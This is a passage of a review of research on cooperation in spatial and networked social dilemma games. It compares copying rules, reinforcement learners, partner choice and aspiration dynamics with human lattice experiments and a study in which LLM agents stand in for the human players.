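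Wang and colleagues varied temptation, but their abstract doesn't give the range, so their finding can't be compared directly with the thresholds for copying rules. Far-sighted agents may respond less to temptation, because defecting earns them T for one round, while retaliation or the collapse of a cluster can lose them R in many later rounds.

In Weng and Lee's model, the discount factor affected cooperation when exploration was weak, but no discount factor prevented the collapse of cooperation when exploration was strong. Ku and colleagues likewise found that tabular Q-learners needed a high discount factor to cooperate.

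Valuing the future can also encourage defection. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo and colleagues found that deep Q-learners with higher discount factors defected more readily in two games that resemble simple video games. In one of them, Gathering, agents collect apples and can temporarily knock out a rival. This takes time now but leaves more apples for later, so agents that value the future have more reason to do it. The researchers varied the supply of apples instead of T, and when apples were very abundant, even far-sighted agents didn't learn to defect.

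The effect of network size also depended on the game. Larger networks led to more defection in Gathering, where defecting is the more complex behaviour, and less defection in Wolfpack, where agents must coordinate to hunt together.

### Number of neighbours and path length

In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) gave each of 32 agents its own neural network and placed them on graphs instead of a lattice. In each round, every agent plays a randomly chosen neighbour and may also play neighbours that chose it. Each agent sees only the opponent's last action, so it can learn one of four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, repeat the opponent's last action, or do the opposite. Agents that repeat the opponent's last action are called retaliators.

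Son and colleagues held temptation fixed, with the benefit of cooperation always five times its cost (a dilemma strength of 0.25). They used 100 graphs of each of three types and measured how often both players defected at the end of 100,000 rounds.

More neighbours led to more mutual defection. On random graphs, most runs ended in complete mutual defection once the chance of a link between any two agents exceeded 0.2, which corresponds to about six neighbours per agent. Mutual defection also increased on scale-free graphs as they became denser.

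Mutual defection was also more common on graphs with a short average path, meaning that few steps separate one agent from another:

| Graph | Long average path | Short average path |
|---|---|---|
| Random | No threshold given | Above 0.8 when the path was under 2.5, with one exception |
| Scale-free | At most 0.6 when the path was over 3 | Above 0.8 on many graphs when the path was under 2.5 |
| Small-world | Below 0.6 when the path was over 3.5 | Above 0.9 in some runs when the path was under 3 |

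These figures are the shares of interactions in which both players defected. A low share doesn't necessarily mean high cooperation, because one player may have exploited the other in the remaining interactions.

To explain the effect of neighbours, Son and colleagues consider an agent that always plays against the same retaliator. With T = 0.3, R = 0.2, P = −0.2, S = −0.3 and a discount factor of 0.99, constant cooperation is worth 20 in total, alternating between the two actions about 0.15, and constant defection −19.5. Cooperation remains the best reply as long as the discount factor is above

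(T − R)/(T − P) = 0.2.

On the dilemma-strength scale, this threshold is r/(1 + r), which would rise to 0.5 at r = 1. An agent with many neighbours is less likely to face another retaliator next, and Son and colleagues argue that this has an effect like that of a lower discount factor.

Their result also helps to interpret Ku and colleagues' finding that cooperation declines when agents have more than three neighbours. Ku and colleagues attribute the decline to the growing number of states, but Son and colleagues' agents have only two states however many neighbours they have. Having more neighbours can apparently reduce cooperation even when it doesn't increase the number of states.

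The evidence on path length is weaker. On random and scale-free graphs, paths become shorter as agents gain neighbours, so the effects of path length and neighbour count are hard to separate. On small-world graphs, the average number of neighbours is fixed at four, but the rewiring that shortens paths also breaks up groups of mutual neighbours. Son and colleagues suggest that defection spreads faster when paths are short. Weng and Lee's agents cooperated as much on the lattice as on a random network of the same size, although the average path is about 15 steps on the lattice and should be about six on the random network. The agents' shared neural network may explain this, because a change in behaviour reaches all of them at once and doesn't have to travel along the links.

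### Clusters formed by refusing to play

On a fixed lattice, cooperators benefit from each other only if they are close together. If agents can choose their partners, cooperators can refuse to play with defectors and so play mostly with each other, even where the two kinds are mixed.

Ren and Zeng (2024), in *Enhancing Cooperation through Selective Interaction and Long-term Experiences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, placed 900 agents on a wrapped lattice with four neighbours each. Each agent uses one network to choose whether to cooperate and another to choose which neighbours to play with. (LR2 agents also have two networks, but use the second only to rate neighbours.) Two neighbours play only if both agree, and each agent takes the same action towards all its partners. By default, agents remember the last four rounds.

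The game was the weak prisoner's dilemma, with the temptation to defect, b, between 1 and 2. Nearly all agents cooperated up to b = 1.20 (98.7% at that value), but only 29.4% did at b = 1.26. In a comparable imitation model, 54% of agents cooperated at b = 1.1. Agents that learned only whether to cooperate did worse than those that also chose their neighbours, so partner choice contributed to the result.

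In Ren and Zeng's snapshots at b = 1.2, however, small clusters of cooperators survive the early spread of defection before agents have learned to choose partners well. Later, cooperators inside a cluster play with each other, and those on its edge tend to avoid the defectors outside. On a straight edge, a cooperator has three cooperating neighbours and scores 3 whether or not it plays with the defector opposite. That defector has no other cooperating neighbour, so it scores b if they play and nothing if they don't. Defectors gradually switch to cooperating, and the clusters expand.

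The agents were only moderately selective. Early in training at b = 1.2, neighbouring cooperators played each other in about 77% of rounds and neighbouring defectors in about 45%. If both sides decided independently, these figures imply that cooperators accepted other cooperators about 88% of the time and defectors accepted other defectors about 67%. In the weak game, an agent that plays a defector earns nothing but also loses nothing, which may explain why agents did not reject defectors more often. With S below P, cooperators would have a direct reason to refuse.

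The reward also favours clusters. Ren and Zeng write that their approach needs no external incentives, but agents don't learn from their own payoffs alone. If n neighbours act as the agent does and m act differently, its reward is

[(n + 1) × own payoff − m × average payoff of the other action] / 5,

where the average covers the whole population. The table applies this formula at b = 1.2, assuming that all four neighbours agree to play and ignoring payoffs from earlier rounds. It uses the average payoffs that Ren and Zeng report, 3.52 for cooperators and 1.44 for defectors.

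| Cooperating neighbours | Reward for cooperating | Reward for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.15 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.46 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 2.11 | −0.67 |
| 4 | 4.00 | −1.86 |

In the game itself, defecting yields at least as high a payoff as cooperating, whatever the neighbours do. Under this reward, cooperating is better when at least two neighbours cooperate, so agents gain by matching their neighbours. As in the reputation models, part of the cooperation comes from the changed reward.

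### Choosing partners without a lattice

In a second experiment, Son and colleagues gave the agents no positions. Each of the 32 agents could choose any other agent as its partner in each round, using a separate network trained on the resulting payoffs. Payoffs were the same as before, so temptation again did not vary. Agents saw the last 1, 5 or 10 actions of the others, with or without a code that identified each agent. Son and colleagues ran each of the six combinations 20 times for 200,000 rounds.

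Mutual cooperation became the most common outcome in five of the six combinations, although most of the densely connected random graphs in the first experiment had ended in mutual defection. Agents attracted partners if they mainly cooperated, but not if they mainly exploited others. This sorted the agents much as a cluster does, but entirely through their choice of partners.

A longer record of past actions slowed the recovery of cooperation but didn't significantly change its final level. When agents see only one past action, a defector can't tell an unconditional cooperator from a retaliator, so exploitation is risky. A record of five or ten actions reveals the difference, because retaliators have sometimes defected. Defectors then exploit the unconditional cooperators, and cooperation recovers only after most of these have learned to retaliate.

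When agents knew their opponent's identity but saw only its last action, mutual cooperation rose to about 40% of interactions early on, then fell to 20% and kept declining. Son and colleagues' explanation is that a defector only has to learn to exploit the one agent it selects, while a popular cooperator has to learn to retaliate against every defector that selects it. When agents saw five or ten past actions, they relied less on identity, and mutual cooperation exceeded 50%.

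These results suggest that the rules of partner choice matter a great deal in Ren and Zeng's model. Its agents can also tell their neighbours apart, because each neighbour always has the same place in the network's input. But a cooperator can refuse to play a defector, whereas Son and colleagues' agents must play whoever selects them. A defector on the lattice also can't single out one victim, because it must take the same action towards everyone it plays.

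The two studies seem to disagree about whether a longer memory increases cooperation. Ren and Zeng found that it did. When agents used only the latest round, cooperation fell from 64% to 19% as b rose from 1.20 to 1.22, while agents that remembered four rounds still cooperated at a high level. Son and colleagues found this benefit among agents that knew their opponents' identities, but not among anonymous agents. Ren and Zeng's agents are closer to those that knew their opponents, because their neighbours are fixed.

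## Cases where cooperation rises with the parameter

Clusters of defectors can survive at a moderate parameter value and be replaced by cooperators at a higher one. This is expected when the parameter is the synergy factor of a public goods game, because a higher factor makes contributing more worthwhile. It is rare when the parameter is temptation. Segovia-Martin's results show that under unconditional imitation, cooperation rises slightly with temptation at some values. Larger increases occur in a few models of copying agents that each add something to the standard model. There appears to be no lattice model of reinforcement learners with standard payoffs in which cooperators take over as temptation rises.

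### Copying only when dissatisfied

Under the win-stay, lose-learn rule, an agent keeps its action unless its payoff is below its aspiration level, in which case it considers copying a neighbour. *Win-stay-lose-learn promotes cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma game* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2012) tested this rule with the weak game on wrapped lattices of at least 100 by 100 cells, with four neighbours per agent. Dissatisfied agents applied the Fermi rule with K = 0.1. A dissatisfied defector surrounded by defectors has only defection to copy, so it stays a defector, whereas under win-stay, lose-shift it would switch.

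Suppose every agent aspires to a total payoff of 1.6, or 0.4 per game. Whether an agent is satisfied then depends on its action and its number of cooperating neighbours:

| Cooperating neighbours | Cooperator | Defector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Scores 0, dissatisfied | Scores 0, dissatisfied |
| 1 | Scores 1, dissatisfied | Scores b, satisfied only if b is at least 1.6 |
| 2 or more | Scores at least 2, satisfied | Scores at least 2b, satisfied |

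As b passes 1.6, the only agents whose satisfaction changes are defectors with exactly one cooperating neighbour.

Whether a small cluster of cooperators can grow depends on these defectors. In a two-by-two block of cooperators surrounded by defectors, each cooperator scores 2 and is satisfied. Each defector beside the block has one cooperating neighbour and scores b. If b is 1.5, this defector is dissatisfied. When it compares itself with the cooperator next to it, it copies that cooperator with a probability of about 0.99, so the block grows. If b is 1.7, the defector is satisfied and the block stays as it is.

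In Liu and colleagues' simulations, which began with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors, about 70% of agents cooperated when the temptation b was at most 1.6. Above that value, cooperation dropped to a low level. With fixed aspirations, higher temptation therefore reduces cooperation, as it usually does.

### When expectations change

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic aspiration based on Win-Stay-Lose-Learn rule in Spatial Prisoners Dilemma Game*, kept this rule but let each agent's aspiration level move 1% of the way towards its latest payoff each round. They used a 100 by 100 lattice, again with four neighbours, the weak game and an even initial mix. They ran 20 simulations of 100,000 rounds for each setting.

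With an initial aspiration of 1.6, higher temptation (b) increased cooperation instead of reducing it. Cooperation was close to zero when b was below 1.6, but exceeded 0.2 when b was higher. The table compares the two versions of the rule. Liu and colleagues state aspirations per neighbour, so their values are multiplied by four here.

| Initial total aspiration | Cooperation with fixed aspirations | Cooperation with changing aspirations |
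|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 at every b | 0.50 at every b |
| 0.8 | 0.47 at every b | 0.47 at every b |
| 1.6 | About 0.7 up to b = 1.6, then low | Near 0 below b = 1.6, above 0.2 from there on |
| 2.4 | Nearly 1 up to b = 1.2, then lower | Hardly any for b above 1 |
| 3.2 | None, even for b slightly above 1 | Hardly any for b above 1 |

At b = 1.2, the lattice with changing aspirations first moves towards cooperation, as it does with fixed ones. Defectors gain ground at the start, but cooperators form small clusters, expand and occupy most of the lattice by about round 100. Their success then raises their aspirations. After about 90 rounds, a cooperator that has scored 4 in every round has an aspiration above 3, so a single defecting neighbour makes it dissatisfied by reducing its payoff to 3. It may then copy that defector, which lowers the payoffs of its other neighbours and makes them dissatisfied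 too. Defection spreads in this way, and by about round 200 cooperators have almost disappeared.

Shi and colleagues trace the start of this chain reaction to agents with one cooperating and three defecting neighbours. When b is 1.2, such an agent scores 1 if it cooperates and 1.2 if it defects. Neither payoff satisfies it, so it keeps switching between the two strategies. Its neighbours' payoffs rise and fall with each switch, and their expectations rise above the lower of the two payoffs they receive. Very few such agents are needed to start the chain reaction. At b = 1.2, cooperators had a chance of surviving only if they made up more than 95% of the initial population, and were certain to survive only above 99%.

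When b is 1.6 or more, an agent with one cooperating neighbour may still switch from cooperation to defection, but it is then satisfied and stops switching. The lattice soon freezes. Aspiration levels continue to rise, but as long as an agent's payoff stays the same, its aspiration level approaches that payoff without passing it, so the agent remains satisfied.

Most cooperators above the threshold are survivors from the starting mixture. Initially, half of all agents cooperate, and 11 in 16 of these have at least two cooperating neighbours, so about 34% of all agents are satisfied cooperators. Some of them later lose cooperating neighbours and defect. Defectors have little reason to start cooperating, since those with a cooperating neighbour are satisfied and the others have no cooperator to copy. A final level somewhat above 20% is therefore plausible, well below the initial 50%. The higher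 temptation preserves some of the initial cooperators, but they do not spread into clusters of defectors.

In both versions of the rule, raising b above 1.6 satisfies the same defectors, and the lattice then changes little. This prevents cooperators from spreading when aspirations are fixed, but it prevents the later collapse of cooperation when aspirations change.

Shi and colleagues found the reversal only for initial aspirations above 1 and up to 2, with the threshold where b equals the initial aspiration. At an initial aspiration of 2.4, higher temptation helped defection spread. A group of nine agents that kept switching could start the chain reaction at b = 1.7, compared with sixteen at b = 1.2. The reversal may depend on everyone starting with the same aspiration. In a mixed population, some agents would aspire to more than b and keep switching even at high temptation, which could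 set off the collapse there too.

### Temptations that evolve

In *On Evolutionary Spatial Heterogeneous Games*, Fort (2007) gave each agent its own temptation payoff, T, drawn at random between a minimum and a maximum. The other payoffs were those of the weak game. Agents had four neighbours and used unconditional imitation, on grids from 100 by 100 to 500 by 500 cells. In one version, each cell kept its original T. In the other, an agent that copied its highest-scoring neighbour adopted that neighbour's T as well as its action.

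When the temptation values were fixed, cooperation generally fell as the maximum rose. When the values evolved and the minimum was 1, the results matched those of a lattice with one uniform temptation for maximums up to 1.5. Above 1.5, cooperation stepped up to a higher level than it had between 4/3 and 1.5, which Fort describes as unexpected.

The maximum limits only the initial draw, so it is not the temptation that agents end up with. Raising it from 1.5 to 2 increases the initial average from 1.25 to 1.5, but it also makes the agents more varied. Selection then changes the average again:

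| Minimum | Maximum | Initial average T | Final average T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.615 |
| 0 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.42 |

Even the final average T across the lattice is a poor measure of the temptation among active defectors. A cooperator's own T does not affect its score, so cooperators can pass on any value without gaining or losing by it. In a run with a minimum T of 0, every agent that ended with a T below 1 was a cooperator, so the average T among active defectors was higher than the average for the whole lattice.

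Within a run, average temptation first rose quickly while cooperation dropped, then declined while cooperation recovered. Fort's result shows that cooperation increases with the maximum allowed temptation, but it doesn't show that cooperation increases when every agent faces a higher temptation. Cooperation was generally higher when the varied temptations stayed fixed than when they evolved.

### A third type of player

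Higher temptation can also reduce defection if the lattice contains a type of player that benefits when ordinary cooperators become scarce. In *Suppressing defection by increasing temptation*, Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki (2024) added "smart cooperators", which reward cooperators, punish defectors and avoid being exploited, but incur a cost in every game. The table shows each row player's payoffs when the reward is 0.5, the punishment is 1 and the cost is 0.6.

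| | Against a smart cooperator | Against a cooperator | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart cooperator | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Cooperator | 1.5 | 1 | −0.1 |
| Defector | −1 | T | 0 |

Agents used the Fermi rule with K = 0.1 on lattices of at least 1,000 by 1,000 cells. One update in a million was random, so that no type could disappear permanently.

At T = 1, defectors dominated and smart cooperators were almost extinct. As T rose, the share of defectors gradually fell and the share of smart cooperators grew. Lee and colleagues attribute this to a cycle like rock-paper-scissors. Defectors displace ordinary cooperators, ordinary cooperators displace smart ones because they receive the reward without bearing the cost, and smart cooperators displace defectors. A higher T helps defectors displace ordinary cooperators. Smart cooperators then face fewer ordinary cooperators, so they spread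 and displace more defectors.

This is a real reversal, and T is an ordinary payoff. It comes closest to a change from defection at a lower temptation to cooperation at a higher one. But it depends on the third type, because there would be no cycle with only cooperators and defectors. Lee and colleagues found it mainly when smart cooperation was costly and punishment was strong.

*Evolutionary dynamics of cooperation in neutral populations* (2017) describes a similar effect with two populations on one lattice. Raising the temptation in one population reduced its own share of cooperators but increased the share of cooperators from the other population, where temptation stayed at 1.05.

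### Larger synergy factors

In a public goods game, defectors can hold out at a moderate synergy factor r and die out at a higher one. Flores, Amaral and colleagues (2022), in *Cooperation in regular lattices*, examined a version in which an agent's payoff comes only from the group made up of itself and its neighbours. With eight neighbours the group has nine members. If N of an agent's neighbours contribute one unit each, its payoff is

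- r(N + 1)/9 − 1 if it cooperates
- rN/9 if it defects.

A cooperator therefore outscores a defector when r(1 + N_C − N_D)/9 > 1, where N_C and N_D are the numbers of cooperating neighbours of the cooperator and the defector, respectively.

When a line of defectors one cell wide reaches into a large cluster of cooperators, the defector at its tip touches one other defector and seven cooperators. That defector is the only one touched by the three cooperators ahead of it, so each of them also has seven cooperating neighbours. On a straight edge between cooperators and defectors, a cooperator has only five cooperating neighbours and a defector has only three.

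| Position | Payoff at r = 6 | Payoff at r = 9.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator on a straight edge | 3.00 | 5.33 |
| Defector on a straight edge | 2.00 | 3.17 |
| Cooperator ahead of the line's tip | 4.33 | 7.44 |
| Defector at the line's tip | 4.67 | 7.39 |

At r = 6, the cluster can expand along its straight edges while the line of defectors pushes further into it, so cooperators and defectors both survive. At r = 9.5, the cooperators ahead of the line earn a higher payoff than the defector at its tip and can push the line back. The change comes at r = 9, where the two payoffs are equal. In simulations with almost no noise, Flores and colleagues found that defectors survived inside an expanding cluster at r = 8.82 and died out at r = 9.09.

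With eight neighbours, each group has nine agents, so the game is no longer a dilemma when the synergy factor r exceeds 9. At low noise, the lattice lets cooperators and defectors coexist for r between 4.5 and 9, whereas cooperators die out below 9 if each agent's group is drawn afresh from the whole population. With four neighbours, this version of the game has no such range, and cooperators die out below r = 5.

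Cooperators do better in the classic public goods game, where each agent also takes part in the groups centred on its neighbours. With four neighbours and r = 4, about 54% of agents cooperated at low noise. This is still a real dilemma, because an agent gets only 0.8 back from each unit it contributes to a group of five.

On the prisoner's dilemma scale, the same results look like an ordinary effect of temptation. If agents also play against themselves, a synergy factor r corresponds to a dilemma strength of 1/(r − 1), so raising r from 6 to 9.5 lowers the dilemma strength from 0.2 to about 0.12. Cooperators take over because the game has become easier. In Wang and colleagues' study of local influence, a larger r instead makes the game harder, and clusters of cooperators are larger and more compact when r is small.

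In *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning*, when reinforcement learners can opt out of the game, cooperation does not consistently increase with the synergy factor r between 2.13 and 2.50. In this range, agents waver between opting out and defecting. Giving more weight to future rewards is also less helpful, because the behaviour of others is harder to predict.

### Greediness and reinforcement learners

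Zheng and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Zhang, Wu and Wang in which reinforcement learners on several types of network cooperated most when they were moderately greedy. "Greediness" here most likely means the aspiration level, which is part of the learning rule, rather than the temptation to defect, so the result probably isn't a reversal. Liu and colleagues use the word for an aspiration level that is too high.

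In their own results, cooperation peaks at an intermediate aspiration level. At b = 1.2, it rises from 47% to about 70% and then to nearly 100% as the fixed aspiration per game increases from 0.2 to 0.4 to 0.6. At 0.8 it collapses, because almost everyone is dissatisfied and keeps copying. Since the payoffs are the same throughout, this peak doesn't show whether a higher temptation helps cooperation.

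Among reinforcement learners on a lattice, cooperation appears to fall with temptation or depend on it only weakly. Zheng and colleagues review pairwise games and describe no case in which learners move from defection to cooperation as temptation rises. Raising temptation did not make cooperators take over among Mangold and colleagues' Q-learners. Ku and colleagues write that a larger temptation weakens the inclination to cooperate, although they did not vary temptation in their main simulations.

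Results from other networks are similar. *Learning and innovative elements of strategy adoption rules expand cooperative network topologies* (2007) compares Q-learning with copying the best neighbour on small-world and scale-free networks. As temptation increased, cooperation fell rapidly among copying agents, while among Q-learners it stayed fairly stable but did not rise, even at a temptation payoff above 6.

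Cooperation could also rise with temptation (T) among reinforcement learners, particularly if their aspirations adapt. In Tanabe and Masuda's two-player model, raising T alone can make it easier to escape mutual defection. On a lattice, however, the larger payoff from exploiting a cooperator could reinforce defection along the edge of a cluster. Testing which effect prevails would require varying T alone for lattice learners with adaptive aspirations, starting from both cooperative and defecting clusters.

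## People and language models in networked games

Modellers chose the update rules described so far, often for their simplicity, and cooperators can withstand much more temptation under some rules than under others. Experiments with people can show whether any of these rules resembles real decisions. In a typical experiment, each participant takes the place of one agent on a network and makes a single choice each round that applies to all neighbours. The participant then sees what the neighbours did and, usually, what they earned. For comparison, experimenters also run the game with neighbours who change every round, so that lasting clusters cannot form. If clusters protect cooperators, people should cooperate more when their neighbours stay the same.

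### Three experiments with no benefit from the network

Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, divided 400 biology students into 25 groups of 16. Each group played 25 rounds on a wrapped 4 by 4 lattice, where everyone had four neighbours. The payoffs in euros were T = 0.40, R = 0.30, P = 0.10 and S = 0, which gives a dilemma strength of r = 0.5. Cooperation began at 70.0% in the 15 groups with fixed neighbours and 70.6% in the 10 groups that the experimenters reshuffled every round. It declined in both treatments, with no significant difference between them. No stable clusters of cooperators appeared.

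In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010) put 169 students on a 13 by 13 lattice, which leaves more room for clusters than one with 16 cells. Each student had eight neighbours, as in Nowak and May's model but without self-interaction. A defector earned 10 cents from each cooperating neighbour, two cooperators earned 7 cents each, and anyone facing a defector earned nothing. This is the weak prisoner's dilemma with temptation b = 10/7, or about 1.43. With fixed neighbours, cooperation started above 50% and settled at around 20% after about 25 of the 47 rounds. The same people then played 60 rounds with changing neighbours, and cooperation stayed near 20%. When they returned to fixed neighbours for 58 rounds, cooperation started at 32% and soon fell back.

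The largest experiment used the same payoffs and involved 1,229 students aged 17 and 18 from 42 Spanish schools (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012, *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*). The researchers placed 625 of them on a 25 by 25 lattice with four neighbours each, and the other 604 on a network where the number of neighbours ranged from 2 to 16. Over 51 rounds, cooperation fell from about 60% to about 30% on both networks, along nearly identical curves, whereas many copying models predict much more cooperation on the second kind of network.

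These low levels are stronger evidence against copying with eight neighbours than with four. With eight, unconditional imitation predicts far more cooperation than Grujić and colleagues observed. Segovia-Martin's lattices reached 88% at T = 1.45, and there is no break point between that value and 1.43. On a 13 by 13 lattice, simulations by Grujić and colleagues ended with either no cooperators or almost all cooperators, never with an intermediate level like the one they observed. With four neighbours, b = 1.43 falls in the range where Schweitzer and colleagues found that cooperators are a minority even under unconditional imitation, so the 30% on the Spanish students' lattice doesn't by itself rule out copying. Individual decisions provide a better test of copying than the overall level of cooperation.

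### Do people copy successful neighbours?

Zheng and colleagues cite an estimate that imitation explains 62% of choices. This figure comes from Traulsen and colleagues' fixed-neighbour groups and applies only to the start of the game. It counts every choice that matched the action of the highest scorer in the neighbourhood. The share of choices that did not match fell by about 4% of its value each round, from 38% to roughly 15% by the end.

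Even the 62% overstates how much people copied, because with only two actions, someone choosing at random would match the best scorer half the time. Traulsen and colleagues allow for this in their simulations. If 38% of choices contradict imitation, about another 38% must be random choices that match it by chance, so 76% of choices are random and only 24% are imitation. By the same reasoning, imitation would account for about 70% of choices in the last rounds.

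Participants also switched when they had nobody different to copy. Cooperators surrounded by cooperators defected 28% of the time, but there were only 45 such cases. Defectors surrounded by defectors cooperated in 25% of 1,400 cases. Pure copying cannot produce these switches, which break up clusters from the inside. When Traulsen and colleagues included this much random choice in their simulations, fixed and changing neighbours produced almost the same level of cooperation.

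The growing share of apparent imitation has another explanation. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the same data in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* and found that defection was almost always the best-scoring action in the neighbourhood, so anyone who defected, for whatever reason, seemed to be copying a successful neighbour.

To separate copying from coincidence, researchers can move each person's sequence of actions to a random place on the lattice, where any match with the new neighbours must be accidental. In the experiment with 169 students, over 70% of actions matched the best scorer's, but this was no more than expected by chance. In the questionnaire afterwards, nobody reported imitating the best neighbour. In the data from the 4 by 4 lattices, the match was slightly but significantly better than chance.

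People responded more clearly to what their neighbours did, in a pattern called moody conditional cooperation. In the last part of the 169-person experiment, participants who had just cooperated were more than 50% likely to do so again if at least three of their eight neighbours had cooperated. Those who had just defected rarely cooperated, and did so slightly less often when more neighbours had cooperated. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found the same pattern on both of their networks. The payoff differences their participants saw on screen did not predict what they did next. *A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments* (2014) reports support for moody conditional cooperation in all three lattice experiments it covers, but no significant evidence for copying the best neighbour or for pairwise comparison.

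This pattern helps to explain why the network made so little difference. If people ignore scores, they don't copy a cluster's high earners. In *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012), simulated players who respond only to their neighbours' actions reach the same low but nonzero level of cooperation on every network, and the network mainly affects how earnings are distributed among them. The pattern doesn't prove that people follow a rule based on their neighbours' actions, however, since the Bush–Mosteller learners of Ezaki and colleagues produce it without observing anyone.

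A single rule for everyone also leaves out large differences between people. In the last part of the 169-person experiment, 69 participants defected and nine cooperated almost regardless of what their neighbours did. The nine cooperators had an average of 1.33 neighbours of their own kind, compared with 0.39 expected by chance, but they were too few to establish that cooperators cluster.

The best evidence that payoffs matter comes from an experiment that hid neighbours' earnings from some participants. In *Do people imitate when making decisions?* (Grujić and Lenaerts, 2020), 144 people played 50 rounds on 4 by 4 lattices, with T = 6, R = 5, P = 1 and S = 0 (r = 0.25). Eighty saw their neighbours' actions and earnings, and 64 saw only the actions. Cooperation fell from about 50% to between 30 and 40% in both treatments, but participants who could see earnings reacted more strongly when a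 neighbour earned more than they did. In the regression, a ten-point gap raised the odds of switching actions by about 90% when earnings were visible and about 30% when they were hidden.

That result suggests that people copy to some extent when they can see who is doing well. The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks, because the analysis treats every decision as independent although participants within each of the nine sessions influenced one another. Grujić and Lenaerts also point out that a large payoff gap may simply provoke a stronger emotional reaction. Even if people do copy, this doesn't necessarily help cooperation, because copying spreads defection where defectors earn the most.

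### When fixed neighbours help

Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, argue that most earlier experimenters had chosen games in which theory predicts no benefit from a network. In a copying model, cooperation should succeed when B/c, the benefit to each neighbour divided by the cost per neighbour, is greater than the number of neighbours, k. For payoffs that do not split neatly into a benefit and a cost, the ratio becomes

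(T + R − P − S)/(T + P − R − S).

The condition is r < 1/(k − 1) on the dilemma-strength scale and b < (k + 1)/(k − 1) in the weak game. The limit on b is therefore 5/3 with four neighbours and about 1.29 with eight.

Two experiments tested cooperation among people arranged in rings, where each person's neighbours are the nearest people on either side. In the first, 109 Yale students played 50 rounds with two neighbours each and a benefit of six times the cost. Cooperation stayed high when neighbours were fixed but declined when they changed every round. In the second, 1,163 people recruited online played 15 rounds. The ratio of benefit to cost (B/c) was 2, 4 or 6, and the number of neighbours (k) was also 2, 4 or 6, giving nine combinations. With fixed neighbours, cooperation levelled off when B/c was greater than k and kept falling otherwise. Cooperators formed clusters only when B/c was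 greater than k, and defectors then no longer earned significantly more than cooperators. When neighbours were shuffled, cooperation declined even if B/c was greater than k.

The table compares all five studies. The ratio is B/c or its general form.

| Study | Network | Neighbours | Ratio | Ratio above number of neighbours? | Cooperation with fixed neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | Lattice | 4 | 3 | No | Fell from 70% |
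| Grujić and colleagues (2010) | Lattice | 8 | 5.67 | No | Fell to about 20% |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues | Lattice | 4 | 5.67 | Yes | Fell to about 30% |
| Grujić and Lenaerts | Lattice | 4 | 5 | Yes | Fell to 30–40% |
| Rand and colleagues, students | Ring | 2 | 6 | Yes | Stayed high |
| Rand and colleagues, online | Ring | 2, 4 or 6 | 2, 4 or 6 | In three of nine combinations | Levelled off in those three |

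The condition explains the first two failures but not the third and fourth. Rand and colleagues suggest that the Spanish school students may have experimented more than older participants, and note that each network was run only once. These points don't explain the later result of Grujić and Lenaerts, who ran nine groups with payoffs chosen to meet the condition and had expected 45 to 60% cooperation.

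Random switching could explain both exceptions. In the games where B/c was greater than k, cooperators surrounded by cooperators defected only 5.1% of the time. Rand and colleagues calculate that this rate raises the required ratio from 4 to 4.99 when people have four neighbours. If the calculation also holds for a lattice, a ratio of 5 barely meets the requirement, and slightly more switching would undermine cooperation. The condition is then harder to use for prediction, because the switching rate is known only after the experiment.

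The success on the rings doesn't show that people copied each other, either. When B/c is greater than k, a cooperator with one cooperating neighbour gains more than the total cost of cooperating with all its neighbours. People who cooperate as long as they come out ahead would keep doing so under the same condition, without comparing themselves with anybody. Rand and colleagues mention this possibility.

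### Language models in the participants' places

Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues repeated the Spanish experiment in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (June 2026), replacing the students with large language models, AI systems that generate text from a written prompt. They kept the two networks and the payoffs of T = 10, R = 7, P = 0 and S = 0, so b was again about 1.43. In every round after the first, each agent received a prompt listing its neighbours' latest actions and payoffs, and answered "green" (cooperate) or "brown" (defect). The colours made it harder for the model to recognise the game.

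The language models respond only to the recent play described in the prompt. Their weights stay fixed throughout the game, so they do not learn as Q-learners or neural-network learners do.

The researchers first compared nine models on the lattice. Cooperation differed greatly between models, so the researchers used the one closest to the human results, a version of Llama 4, for the rest of the study. The table compares the Llama 4 agents with the students. The spread is the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates, in percentage points.

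| Network | People, average | People, spread | Llama 4, average | Llama 4, spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed neighbours | 36.8% | 17.0 | 29.1% | 6.9 |
| Varied network, fixed neighbours | 40.5% | 15.8 | 31.4% | 14.8 |
| Lattice, changing neighbours | 29.2% | 20.9 | 23.8% | 4.7 |
| Varied network, changing neighbours | 32.2% | 20.9 | 36.1% | 8.9 |

As a group, the agents behaved somewhat like the students. With fixed neighbours, cooperation dropped early and then levelled off, and it was similar on both networks. The match on the lattice is partly a result of selection, since the researchers picked the model for it, but the similarity between the two networks depends less on that choice. Cooperation declined among agents that saw only the previous round, so a decline like the students' doesn't require learning over many rounds.

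Cooperation rates varied much less from agent to agent than from student to student. If every agent on the lattice had cooperated at random with a probability of 29.1% in each of 51 rounds, the spread in their rates would have been about 6.4 percentage points, close to the 6.9 observed. On the varied network, the distribution of the students' cooperation rates was closer to that of simulated players who cooperated at random at the students' average rate than to that of the Llama 4 agents.

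The agents also responded differently to their neighbours than the students did. Their cooperation often depended more steeply on the number of cooperating neighbours, and on the lattice, their response after defecting ran in the opposite direction from the students'. Replacing 20% of the agents with ones that chose at random brought some results closer to the human data, but these differences remained. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues conclude that similar group behaviour is not enough to show that language models can stand in for people.

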